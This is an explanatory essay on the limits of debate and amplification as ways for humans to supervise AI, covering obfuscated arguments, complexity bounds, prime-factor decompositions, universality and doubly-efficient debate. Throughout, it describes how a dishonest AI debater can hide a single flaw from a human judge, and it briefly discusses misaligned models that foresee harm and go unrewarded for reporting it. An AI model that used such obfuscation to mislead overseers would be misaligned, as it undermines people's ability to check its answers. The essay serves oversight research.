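Barnes and Christiano drew obfuscated argument trees for three physics questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers below a node are together supposed to imply its own dishonest answer. In one tree, answering "yes" to two questions is supposed to imply "It speeds up". The argument fails if some node doesn't follow from the ones below it, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the failure except by looking at every node, and at every early branch they couldn't tell which half contained it.

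An earlier debate, from 2019, is easier to follow in words. The question was which of two pipes squirts water farther. Barnes, who was playing both debaters, believed that without friction they must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest argument went roughly like this:

1. By the Bernoulli principle, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, provided that its height doesn't change and it loses no energy.
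2. Applied to these pipes, the principle suggests that the pressure is higher in one of them.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
4. So the water from that pipe squirts farther.

As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was. The perpetual motion argument is simpler and might have convinced a judge anyway. But the judge would have been comparing the overall strength of two arguments, and the team doubted that such comparisons would work in fields the judge doesn't understand.

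The mistake is probably in step 3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther only if the water in both pipes is moving equally fast. By the same principle, the water in the high-pressure pipe is moving more slowly, and the differences in pressure and speed cancel out when the water leaves the pipe. Someone who works with fluids might have noticed this quickly, so a flaw that one physics-literate person missed may not be hard for a more capable one to find.

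The same doubt applies to the trees from 2020. A reader asked Barnes and Christiano whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if those experts could find the flaws. They replied that they had not done so systematically and would be excited to see others try. Without that test, it is hard to know how many of the flaws a stronger opponent could find.

### Honest arguments were unwieldy too

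Barnes and Christiano also drew parts of two honest argument trees for comparison. One already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the argument expanded. The debaters hardly disagreed at its leaves, where the largest gap was between about 100% and 96%.

A dishonest debater can discredit a long argument by casting slight doubt on each step. If all 30 steps of an argument must hold and each had an independent 96% chance of being right, as the debater claims, the whole argument would have only a 29% chance.

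The judge has to reject these small doubts one at a time, and Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest debater. This is because of the scoring rule. When the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, the honest debater gets the better expected score only if the judge thinks the claim is more than about 98.9% likely. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask of a judge. It seems especially demanding here because the judges were chosen for getting an easy physics question wrong.

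Their other honest tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest debater had the correct answer but would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular node, because whoever wrote the argument hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages could support it. To repair the argument, the debater would have had to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and buoyancy in both water and air.

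### How often did obfuscation work?

Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could create an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They didn't report how many debates they held or how often such an argument led a judge to choose the wrong answer. Most of their evidence is the argument trees and the judgement of people who had spent months working on the rules. Four colleagues took part in many of the debates and helped think through the problems, and paid contractors joined the experiments.

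In August 2020, Barnes planned a tougher test and invited people to try to break the rules, starting with a small pilot. If the pilot didn't reveal problems in the debate mechanism itself, the team would probably next involve more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. By December the team had found a problem in the mechanism that they couldn't fix.

The effect was also less clear in free-text debates. Barnes and Christiano gave examples of obfuscation there, but a dishonest debater who can write anything has easier options, such as ambiguity, distraction and deliberate misreading. Obfuscation was most useful once the structured rules had made those tactics harder to use.

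The debaters were people, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to AI systems. Barnes and Christiano suspected that people may not be naturally good at obfuscation. If so, a model that practised over many thousands of debates could do it better. But the honest debater would also be a model, and could search an argument much faster than Barnes could search her own argument about the pipes.

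## How much does the problem lower what debate can supervise?

A model can search an argument much faster than a person, but its computation is also limited, and a dishonest debater can always make the argument longer. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computation, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater can verify with its own resources. In complexity terms, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces what debate can supervise from PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination, to MA.

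### Why debaters with limited computation reach only MA

The letters in MA stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin is all-knowing but untrustworthy. He sends Arthur one message of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random numbers if he likes. A problem is in MA if both of these hold:

- When the answer is "yes", some message makes Arthur accept with a probability above two-thirds.
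- When the answer is "no", every message leaves that probability below one-third.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this definition to AI systems by making Merlin's message a proposed solution. Arthur works through a long argument for it and can ask for a human judgement wherever a step needs one.

Barnes and Christiano stated the MA limit without proving it, but it follows from the definitions of completeness and soundness. Take any debate protocol that works, and suppose that the honest debaters on both sides run in polynomial time. The one arguing for "yes" may start with a hint, such as a candidate solution. Merlin and Arthur can then replace the debate:

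1. Merlin sends Arthur the hint.
2. Arthur simulates the whole debate. He plays the debater arguing for "yes" with that hint, the honest opponent, and the judge. All three run in polynomial time, so he can manage them all.
3. Arthur accepts if the "yes" side wins.

If the true answer is "yes", the right hint lets the honest debater beat every opponent, so Arthur very probably accepts. If the true answer is "no", the honest opponent beats every debater, even one with a misleading hint, so Arthur very probably rejects. Any problem that the debate can solve is therefore in MA. Hubinger's proofs in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* reach larger classes because they assume optimal play, which polynomial-time debaters cannot always achieve.

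Debate can still save human effort within MA, because Arthur may need a human judgement at every step, while the judge of a debate may have to rule on only one. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, one debater writes out the result of every operation in a computation, the opponent gives the address of one that is wrong, and the judge checks that operation. With 2^20 operations, the judge reads only 23 bits, made up of 20 for the address and three for the operation's two inputs and its output.

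For a computation of 2^60 operations, the judge reads only 63 bits, but the first debater has to write out about 10^18 results and the opponent has to find the wrong one. Adding 40 bits to what the judge reads multiplies the debaters' work by about a trillion. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computation, but real debaters would run out of computation long before the judge had too much to read.

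### Small enough or robust enough

An honest debater who doesn't know where a flaw is can do no better than check random places. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw. That is possible if the argument is small, or if it is so robust that its conclusion could be wrong only if it had many flaws.

An auditor might have a ledger of 2^20 (1,048,576) payments and time to check 1,000 of them. The company claims that none of the payments went to a firm under sanctions. A single bad payment makes this false, and if there is only one, the auditor has a 1,000 in 1,048,576 chance of finding it, or about 0.1%. To have an even chance, the auditor would need to check half the ledger.

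The company also claims that more than 99% of the payments have a receipt. The claim is false only if at least 1% of the payments, or 10,486, have none. In that case, each random check has at least a 1% chance of finding a missing receipt, and the chance that 1,000 checks all miss is at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The auditor would need only 69 checks for an even chance of finding a missing receipt, and 459 for a 99% chance. These numbers hardly depend on the length of the ledger, so 459 checks would also be enough for a billion payments.

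| Flawed entries among 1,048,576 | Chance that 1,000 random checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 61% |
| 10,486 (1%) | 99.996% |

How much the problem limits debate depends on the smallest number of flaws that could make the conclusion wrong, because a dishonest debater chooses the argument and will look for one with few flaws. The formal-logic tree has exactly one false leaf, the fewest possible, however large it grows.

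Both kinds of argument fit within MA. If the argument is small, Merlin can write it out. If it is robust but too long to write out, he can send a short program that produces any step Arthur asks for, and Arthur can check a random sample of steps.

Recursive debate adds little when an argument is small enough to check in full. Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough computation to check every step, both debaters could write out their whole proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human could look for flaws. They still expect debate to help with arguments too large for an unaided person to check, but those arguments may have to be small relative to the computation spent on training.

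### What random search costs in training

In debate, each random check takes a whole debate. Suppose the dishonest debater splits every claim into q subclaims, the debate lasts d rounds, and exactly one of the possible final subclaims is false. If the honest debater picks a subclaim at random each round, the debate reaches the false one with probability 1/q^d. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains that training then needs about q^d debates before the honest debater catches one flaw.

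With two subclaims per round and twenty rounds, the number of debates is about a million. With five subclaims and ten rounds, it is 9,765,625. In both cases this equals the number of leaves in the tree, so splitting the argument does not reduce the work. Either the honest debater usually loses and the protocol is unsound, or someone has to expand the whole tree.

If each of the ten rounds takes 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), catching the flaw in one false argument once would take about 98 billion tokens of debate. In nearly all the other debates, training rewards the dishonest debater for an argument that both debaters know to be wrong.

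Ruling against every long argument by default doesn't help, because honest arguments then lose too, and the difference in reward between an honest argument and an obfuscated one is still only 1/q^d. Human error makes this difference harder to detect. If the judge gets 1% of debates wrong at random, detecting a difference of one in ten million would take on the order of a trillion debates.

These figures apply to an honest debater who has no idea, at any split, which subclaim contains the flaw. Even a weak hunch makes a large difference. The next table shows the effect in a debate with twenty rounds and two subclaims per round.

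| Chance of picking the right half each round | Chance of reaching the flaw |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 |
| 75% | 1 in 315 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 |

If the opponent picked the flawed part 90% of the time in each round, a training run would catch the flaw often enough to learn from it. The severity of the limit depends on how often a dishonest debater can split a claim so that the opponent can't tell which part is flawed. At every step, Barnes and Christiano's recipe needs a subclaim with a 50% chance of containing the flaw, and twenty of those in a row may be hard to find on many subjects. The physics debates don't settle this, because Barnes and Christiano didn't measure how often opponents guessed correctly at each split.

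### Steps an AI can judge and steps a person can judge

A question can be in MA and still be far beyond what debate can supervise in practice. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) consider problems that an AI system can solve in a few steps, but where people cannot judge those steps. Someone would have to break each step into smaller ones that people can judge, which could make the argument much longer.

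In theory, an argument that humans can judge should be at most polynomially longer than the AI system's own version. According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, an ordinary computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, and both human judgement and whatever the AI system does are computations.

But a polynomial can be enormous. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of n^100. If the AI system needs ten steps, the human-judgeable version would have 10^100, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even n^3 turns 1,000 steps into a billion. Complexity theory counts both as polynomial, so the MA limit doesn't distinguish between them, but the difference matters for a training budget.

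They also consider a model that has turned its training data into a very efficient rule of thumb. Suppose the human-judgeable argument has as many steps as the dataset has words, and the model needs only the hundredth root of that number. For a dataset of ten trillion words, the model would reach the answer in about 1.35 steps, while justifying it to a human judge would take ten trillion.

Recursion was supposed to close this gap. Suppose that the AI system needs 1,000 steps, and that explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000. Writing out everything would take a million steps. A debate could manage with 2,000:

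1. The first debater writes out the 1,000 steps as the AI system performs them.
2. The opponent points to one that is wrong.
3. The first debater expands that step into 1,000 human-judgeable ones.
4. The opponent points to one of these, and the judge checks it.

With more levels the saving grows. Three levels would take 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

Brown-Cohen and Irving show why this fails even with two levels. In their model, the AI systems can answer a question with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". A dishonest debater can write out 1,000 steps that all depend on questions neither debater can answer, and fill in answers, exactly one of which is wrong. The opponent cannot tell which step to challenge, so the first debater would have to expand all of them, which takes a million steps again.

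### Why mathematical proof systems do not rescue a human judge

Complexity theory offers two ways to check enormous computations without an opponent. IP = PSPACE implies that a polynomial-time verifier can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a single all-powerful prover, even if the prover lies. The PCP theorem implies that the solution to any NP problem can be rewritten so that a verifier can test it meaningfully by reading three randomly chosen bits.

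The PCP theorem looks particularly useful here because it shows how to rewrite a proof so that the effect of a single flaw spreads over a fixed fraction of the text, where random checks find it. This would make the single sanctioned payment as easy for the auditor to find as the missing receipts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both theorems are false once the computation can consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. A human judge is an oracle, since people can give a verdict on a contract but nobody has the code that produces the verdict.

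The proof of IP = PSPACE shows where the difficulty lies. It turns logic into algebra by writing true as 1 and false as 0. "x and y" becomes x·y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the right answers for 0 and 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. With x = 3 and y = 5, they give 15 and −7.

The verifier uses those other numbers to catch lies. A prover who lies about a large computation ends up giving the verifier a false formula, and two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few values. If they agree at no more than 100 values and the verifier picks one of a million at random, the verifier misses the lie with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

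Suppose one step of the computation asks whether a scientific study has clear methodological flaws. A person can answer this for any real study, which a computer stores as a string of 0s and 1s. But no study is stored as a string that starts with 3, so the verifier has no human judgement to use for such a string. Even if a person gave an answer, there would be no reason to expect it to fit the algebra.

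One could replace the person with a model that predicts the person's verdicts. The model's code is available, so the algebra could in principle apply to it. This would prove what the model outputs, but it would not show whether a person would agree.

Debate's theorem still holds when the judge H is a person, because nobody has to look inside H in the formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H. The opponent's challenges replace the algebra used in a proof with one prover, which is a good reason to use two competing systems when the judge is human. However, the theorem still requires all-powerful debaters.

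### Expertise without a short justification

Debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning, and it deals badly with knowledge that comes from patterns in data. Barnes and Christiano write that experts are justified in being 90% confident in an answer much more often than they can justify that confidence, in a reasonable time, with a written argument a layperson can check at every step.

One reason is that the layperson lacks the expert's concepts. Another is that experts may trust those concepts from experience, without having derived them from anything simpler. A radiologist who has seen thousands of scans may be right to be 90% sure that a shadow is harmless, yet be able to give a patient only a fragment of the reason.

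Debate can still supervise some knowledge of this kind. Suppose a model has found that smooth-edged shadows were harmless in 90% of past cases. If it can state this pattern in words, the claim is robust. A judge with access to the records can check 400 random cases and estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. A few hidden errors can't make a false figure pass this check, because making a true rate of 60% look like 90% takes false entries in 30% of the records.

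A pattern is harder to debate when the model cannot put it into words. The model's confidence may come from thousands of cues that each change the odds slightly, and it may be unable to list them. A full argument would have to establish every cue and how the cues combine. An opponent could cast doubt on any cue, and neither side would know which doubts were justified.

People can check how often the model's hunches have been right, but only on questions whose answers they eventually learn. Debate is meant for the other questions, and relying on the model's record there means assuming that it generalises, which debate does not check.

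This kind of knowledge matters for safety. When a model recommends a plan because of the consequences it expects, Barnes and Christiano want it to tell people what those consequences are. They worry about capable but misaligned models that know what a dangerous action will lead to and know that people would object. Supervisors who knew everything the model knew could foresee the harm and train the model not to propose such plans. But if the model's expectation rests on a pattern that it cannot justify step by step, debate may give it no reward for reporting the danger.

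### How much of this is proven

The MA limit is a theorem if the rules are fixed and the honest debaters on both sides run in polynomial time, as in the proof above. It is less certain that the limit is a real loss, because nobody has proved that MA, or even P, is smaller than PSPACE, although most theorists expect that both are. The loss is provable if the human judge is modelled as a random black box, because PSPACE then contains problems that no single prover can prove to a polynomial-time verifier, and MA contains only problems that a single prover can prove. People's judgements are not random, so this result supports the loss being real but does not prove it.

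Obfuscated arguments also require some subclaims to be too hard for both debaters. The RSA-2048 argument, for example, would stop working if someone found a fast way to factor large numbers. Like other results about complexity classes, the theorem doesn't determine whether debate can handle a particular question, such as one about a bridge or a scan.

Their claim about real tasks is a conjecture. They "believe that many important decisions" have no argument small or robust enough to verify in this way, and they say obfuscation "might be" an important quantitative limitation. The support comes from the physics debates and the general observation that experts know more than they can explain. Neither includes an estimate of how many decisions are affected.

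How much a protocol with better rules could achieve within MA is also unknown. Naive recursion, where the opponent has to pick the false subclaim, needs q^d debates, but a protocol with different rules may need fewer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* reduces the number for robust arguments, but its discussion of open problems does not settle whether any protocol could do the same for fragile ones.

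## Does amplification run into the same limit?

Barnes and Christiano wrote that obfuscated arguments might limit amplification as well as debate, but all their evidence came from debates. When a reader asked how the problem carries over to amplification, Barnes replied with a two-sentence argument and planned a full post. A later reader looked for the post but couldn't find it.

Amplification relies on the current model to answer a person's subquestions. Barnes argued that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Unless people unpack the whole tree of subquestions, they can't always tell whether it uses such a decomposition and gets the wrong answer or uses a good one and gets the right answer.

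### Ten plausible answers

Suppose a person wants to know whether 8,633 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 93. So the person asks the model whether 8,633 has a factor from 2 to 9, from 10 to 19, and so on up to the range from 90 to 92. If all ten answers are "no", the number is prime. This reasoning is valid, and each subquestion looks easier than the original.

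8,633 is 89 × 97, so the answer for the range from 80 to 89 is "yes". Suppose the model can't do the divisions in one go and has only learned that such ranges rarely contain a factor. It answers "no" all ten times and is right nine times, so the person wrongly concludes that 8,633 is prime.

The number 8,641 really is prime, and the same model gives the same ten answers about it.

| Possible factors | True answer for 8,633 | True answer for 8,641 | Model's answer for both |
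|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 79 (eight ranges) | no | no | no |
| 80 to 89 | **yes** | no | no |
| 90 to 92 | no | no | no |
| Conclusion | not prime | prime | prime |

The answers don't let the person tell the two cases apart. Unpacking the tree would, because a copy of the person assigned to the range from 80 to 89 would try ten divisions and find 89. The whole tree needs only 91 divisions, so amplification has no difficulty with a number this small.

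For a twenty-digit number with two ten-digit prime factors, there are about a billion ranges of ten. A model that always answers "no" gets only one of them wrong, and someone who unpacks 1,000 ranges at random has about a one in a million chance of finding that one. The model would score almost perfectly on the subquestions but get the main question wrong. The next model would train on that wrong answer and learn to give it directly, without any ranges to check.

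A good decomposition exists. The person could ask for the remainder when 8,633 divides 2^8632, which the model can find by squaring repeatedly, in 13 rounds. The remainder is 7,020. For a prime it would be 1, so 8,633 isn't prime. Even a number 2,048 binary digits long needs only about 2,000 squarings, few enough to write out every step. An unconstrained system that had learned this test would answer correctly. Amplification would train the same system to give the wrong answer if the person asked about ranges instead.

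Letting the model express doubt doesn't solve the problem, because slight doubts about each of the 2,000 squarings would add up, as they do in long honest arguments in debate. A person who rejects doubtful trees would therefore reject the correct test too.

### Where would a bad decomposition come from?

Amplification in its original form has no dishonest participant looking for subclaims that nobody can settle, but a well-meaning person can still choose bad subquestions. For example, an obvious way to test whether a number is prime is to ask whether it has factors in particular ranges, but the person doesn't know which of those questions the model can answer. In 2021 Rafael Harth, one of the writers listed in LessWrong's *Factored Cognition* index, argued that finding the right subquestions may be most of the work in solving a hard problem.

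Harth compared a person who thinks about a problem for a hundred years with the person at the top of a tree, who has perhaps an hour but any number of assistants. People usually think of good subquestions only after answering earlier ones, and an hour allows only a limited number of rounds of asking and answering. The assistants also have to convey everything they learn to that person as text, which makes it hard to pass on a skill or an intuition.

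In Harth's simple model, each answered subquestion increases a person's understanding by a fixed proportion c, so t subquestions multiply it by (1 + c)^t. If the person with an hour gains 30% from each of 30 subquestions, their understanding grows about 2,600-fold. A lone thinker who gains 0.03% from each subquestion needs about 26,000 subquestions to reach the same level. At five seconds each, this takes about 36 hours.

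The person could ask the assistants which subquestion to ask next, but Harth argued that finding the perfect subquestions is roughly as hard as solving the problem. Harth therefore expected that such a tree would not be superintelligent, and was more hopeful about debate, where capable debaters break down the problem. The discovery of obfuscated arguments reduced that hope.

One reply is that the tree could be large enough to try a vast number of decompositions. With two subquestions per person and 99 levels of assistants, it would contain about 10^30 people. Harth excluded this kind of brute force because no trained model could imitate it. The disagreement is over how much of a tree's work a model can compress.

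### How much can a model compress?

If the person asks five subquestions, each new model has to do about five times as much work in one go as the previous one. It can do this if the problem has a shortcut that training can find. Without a shortcut, it can only guess, and the next cycle builds on its guesses.

For the range questions, nobody knows a practical shortcut when the factors are large enough, so more cycles don't help. This suggests amplification has much the same limit as debate. People can rely on a tree if they can unpack enough of it to find a flaw, or if the model has learned reliable shortcuts for the rest. In the second case, they still need a reason to believe the shortcuts are reliable.

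The five toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 couldn't reveal this difficulty, because whoever wrote the program that chose the subquestions already knew how to split each problem.

### Errors that build up with depth

Ordinary mistakes can also add up across a tree of subquestions. If a wrong answer to any one of five subquestions makes the final answer wrong, and each training cycle adds 0.1% error of its own, the total error rate can reach 0.6% after two cycles, about 3% after three and 16% after four.

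EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, ran an early test on nested arithmetic with a model that was weak by current standards. When it answered directly after seeing ten worked examples, the model got about 15% of the simplest problems right. As the nesting got deeper, it made more mistakes and produced more malformed output, mostly with unbalanced brackets. EleutherAI noted that the final answer is valid only if every step is right, and suggested that the individual steps had become too complex for the model.

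Better models make fewer such mistakes, and repetition removes some of the rest. If a model gets a subquestion wrong 5% of the time at random, the majority of three independent attempts is wrong less than 1% of the time. But a model asked three times whether 8,633 has a factor from 80 to 89 would answer "no" each time, because it lacks the information and always makes the same guess. So an improvement in ordinary reliability, which is easy to measure, is weak evidence of how the model handles questions of this kind.

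### Is the limit weaker, or only harder to notice?

Amplification can reward a model for answers that a person, helped by the current model, approves, instead of training it to imitate what that person would say. This would bring back something like the dishonest debater, because the model would be rewarded for any decomposition the person finds convincing, whether or not its answer is right. The deception could arise without anyone intending it, and there would be no honest debater to object.

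Filan asked Barnes whether AI systems would learn to produce arguments that people wrongly find convincing. She thought this applied somewhat to amplification too, but that amplification was more likely to get lucky and avoid the problem, whereas debate would have it wherever it exists.

The limit is probably weaker in one respect for amplification by imitation, because bad decompositions arise by accident and so should be less common than when a debater is looking for them. Neither Barnes's argument nor the 2018 experiments provide an estimate of how much less common they are. On a hard problem, the obvious decomposition may often be a bad one.

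The failure is also harder to notice in amplification than in debate. In a debate about 8,633, the honest debater would at least tell the judge that one of the ten answers must be wrong. The judge might not believe it, but the objection would be on record. In amplification, the ten answers agree, and the person has no reason to look further. Developers could compare the tree's answer with the model's answer outside the tree and treat a disagreement as a warning. This would catch some errors, but it wouldn't show which answer was right, and it would stop working once the model had trained on the tree's answers.

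### Ascription universality

Before the physics debates began, Christiano had tried to define what a tree would have to achieve for people to trust it. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he argued that whether amplification is safe largely depends on whether HCH, the ideal tree of people that amplification approaches, has a property he called ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation.

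To state this precisely, we need a way to say what a computation believes. We can ask A directly. For C, Christiano allowed any reasonable method. One is to check how C's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327 but would have output 0 if that number were composite, then the program in some sense knows that the number is prime.

He then defined "better informed" from the point of view of an observer. Let E stand for the observer's expectations, E₁ for A's and E₂ for C's. A's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs:

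E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

The observer's best estimate of X is the estimate they expect A to have, whatever they learn about A's and C's beliefs. If A puts the chance of rain at 30% and C puts it at 80%, an observer who hears both figures still puts it at 30%.

No fixed system could dominate every computation, so Christiano let A grow with C and wrote it as A[C]. A family of such systems is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. He was mainly interested in cases where A[C] is only slightly more powerful than C. One purpose is to protect against tricks, so if C proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor that would work, A[C] should know about it.

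The prime-number tree fails this test. Let C be a program that runs the power test on 8,633 and reports that the number is composite. An observer who understands the power test will believe C, even after learning that the tree's answer was "prime". Barnes's argument therefore describes one way a tree can fall short of universality, which is by using a decomposition that leaves out what a simpler computation can show.

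Christiano separated ideal procedures, which assume perfect optimization (as in debate with perfect debaters), from practical ones. Practical procedures have limited computation but may inspect C for hints, for example by training alongside it, looking up examples in its training data or using tools that show what a neural network is computing. He thought that even if the ideal versions were universal, none of the practical versions he listed was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism. The ideal versions also have a problem, because people are likely to behave badly when given arbitrary complicated inputs. He wanted to restrict what each person sees, but this also excludes knowledge that people can use only with large inputs.

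The definition is informal in places, and Christiano called it preliminary. It depends on the observer, since A has to know every fact the observer knows. Christiano did not prove that HCH or any other procedure satisfies it. It is mainly useful for showing which kinds of computation would be hard for a tree to match.

Explicit reasoning is the easier kind. Suppose C has found axioms that predict past data well, and answers new questions by short deductions from them. A tree with access to the same data can follow the deductions, check that the axioms predict the data, conclude that they are probably true, and derive everything C derives. Christiano was also tentatively optimistic about an AI system that designs a new method of reasoning, because a tree that understands why the system designed it that way can trust the method for the same reasons.

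Christiano was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work". He gave the example of a forecasting program that fills in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reads its prediction from one corner. The other entries may also be accurate beliefs about the world, and someone might be able to explain why. But finding that explanation may be much harder than finding the program, and a version that people can follow may be much larger than the program. Christiano hoped that the tree could instead infer what the entries mean from the program's record of success, by searching for the simplest account of why it predicts well. He called this discussion "pretty speculative".

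## Does writing out the whole argument solve the problem?

Obfuscation depends on steps that neither debater can check. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2024, rules out such steps by making the first debater write out the entire human-judgeable argument. The name means that both the honest debater and the judge get by with limited computation. In the simplest version:

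1. Debater A writes out every step.
2. Debater B points to one step that is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If it is wrong, B wins. Otherwise A wins.

Suppose the argument is a running total of 12, 7, 30, 5 and 9. The correct total is 63, but A has to defend 73 and writes the totals 12, 19, 59, 64 and 73. The only mistake is in the third line, where 19 + 30 should be 49. The last two lines add correctly to a wrong total. A has to make a mistake like this somewhere, because if every line followed from the one before, the total would be 63. B redoes the sum and points to the first line that differs, and the judge checks that line by adding 19 and 30.

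Like an obfuscated argument, this one has a single flaw, but B can find it with about as much work as A spent writing the lines. The same rule excludes the argument about RSA-2048. Nobody can confirm in one step that the number has no prime factor below X, so A would have to write out the trial divisions behind that claim, and there are roughly 10^308 of them up to the square root. More computation doesn't help A hide the flaw either, because both debaters follow a procedure that they know in advance and that fixes the number of lines.

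Some steps need a human opinion, such as whether a scientific study has a clear flaw. The debaters predict what a person would say, and people answer only the question that B disputes. The amount of human work in a debate therefore doesn't grow with the length of the argument. After training, the two models debate without human input, and users rely on A's answer unless B objects.

### What the theorems cover

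In the table below, T is the number of steps in the procedure, S is the amount of memory it uses, and l is the length of a question put to a person. K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in people's answers. The entries leave out constant factors.

| Protocol | Honest debater's computation | Judge's computation | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the computation, fixed human answers | T log T | S log T | constant |
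| Writing out every step, fixed human answers | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Writing out every step, human answers that vary | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The first row is the halving game from 2018, in which A states the midpoint of a computation and B picks the false half. It works here because T is small enough that the honest debater can run the whole computation and learn every midpoint. But the judge still has to read a full description of the computation's state in each round. In the second row, B says where the error is, so the judge can skip almost everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as a form of cross-examination.

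If human answers are fixed, these protocols can decide any question that a person could settle by following explicit instructions for T steps, with as many human judgments as the instructions require. If the answers vary, the instructions must lead to the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. Both kinds of protocol also work when A first proposes a solution, such as a plan, and the written argument shows that the solution is good. They can then decide any question in the complexity class MA, which is the most that debaters with limited computation can reach under any rules, although the human work grows with K².

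Honest debaters always win if the human answers are fixed, and win at least 60% of the time if the answers vary. This holds for every question, whatever the opponent does. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that training is much more stable when honesty is the best strategy against every opponent than when the best strategy depends on what the opponent does. They also say that doubly-efficient debate can handle only a limited class of problems.

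Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. The theorems here don't require equal ability, since they give the dishonest debater unlimited computation and ask only that the honest one can carry out the procedure. The need for a truthful model is a stronger objection, because the theorems show that an honest winning strategy exists, but not that training will find it.

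Chen and colleagues use only one debater when changing a small fraction of the human answers wouldn't change the conclusion. If the conclusion would hold even with 1% of the answers changed, the judge needs on the order of 100 human judgments. If the conclusion depends on every answer, a single debater can't convince a judge who checks only a few. The running total above depends on every answer, and B still finds the error, so the second debater is most useful for arguments this fragile.

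### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a researcher who asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what is left. At the step about flaws in one particular study, the debate goes like this:

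1. A states the probability that a randomly chosen person would see a clear flaw, say 75%.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. Because 0.33 is below 0.75, the argument continues as if the study had a flaw.
3. B can object to the 75%. If B does, real people answer the question, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.
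4. If B never objects, the last line of the argument decides the debate.

The random numbers stop a dishonest debater from choosing chance outcomes to suit its case, because the result is random as long as one of the two numbers is truly random. The 2018 theory didn't face this problem because it covered only computations that involve no chance.

A judge can only estimate probabilities, so a dishonest A can still shift each one by slightly less than the judge would notice. Over a long argument, these shifts may add up to a false conclusion. However, if no human probability moves by more than δ, the probability of the final answer moves by at most K × δ. This property is called Lipschitz continuity, and K is the Lipschitz constant.

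K can vary widely between procedures. Suppose 1,000 people all answer "no" to some question, but A claims that each of them has a 0.1% chance of saying "yes". One procedure picks a person at random and reports the answer. Under A's claim, its chance of reporting "yes" rises from 0% to 0.1%, so K is 1. Another procedure asks everyone and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Under A's claim, its chance of reporting "odd" rises from 0% to about 43%, and K is about 1,000.

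Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to require a small K. They argue that if a tiny error in one person's answer can reverse the conclusion, the conclusion means very little, even if someone collects all the real answers. This makes sense for surveys and literature reviews, but is less convincing for a contract, where one misplaced comma can matter.

### Twenty million judgments for one step

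The number of human judgments doesn't depend on T, but it is very large. In the protocol, the judge collects r = 192 × d² × ln 100 answers to the disputed question, where d is 150K, rounded up. For K = 1:

r = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

At ten seconds per answer, one disputed step would take about 55,000 hours, or 28 years of full-time work. Checking all T steps directly takes at most T judgments, so with these constants the protocol saves human effort only if the argument has more than about 20 million steps. If K is 10, the threshold rises to about 2 billion steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the protocol can save effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

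The number is so large because the judge has to notice when A's percentage is off by a sixth of a percentage point. A rougher protocol could probably manage with far fewer answers. Suppose B objects only when A's figure is off by ten points or more. With K = 1, smaller errors change the probability of the final answer by less than ten points, so a wrong answer that would have come out a third of the time still comes out less than half the time. To catch a ten-point error, the judge needs an estimate that is within five points 98% of the time, which takes about 540 people. With K = 10, it takes about 54,000. So the twenty million mostly comes from generous margins in the proof, but the number of people needed still grows with K².

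Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the constants in the Lean version, which differ from the published ones. According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version proves that the protocol gives correct results, but it counts only the questions to human judgment as computing time.

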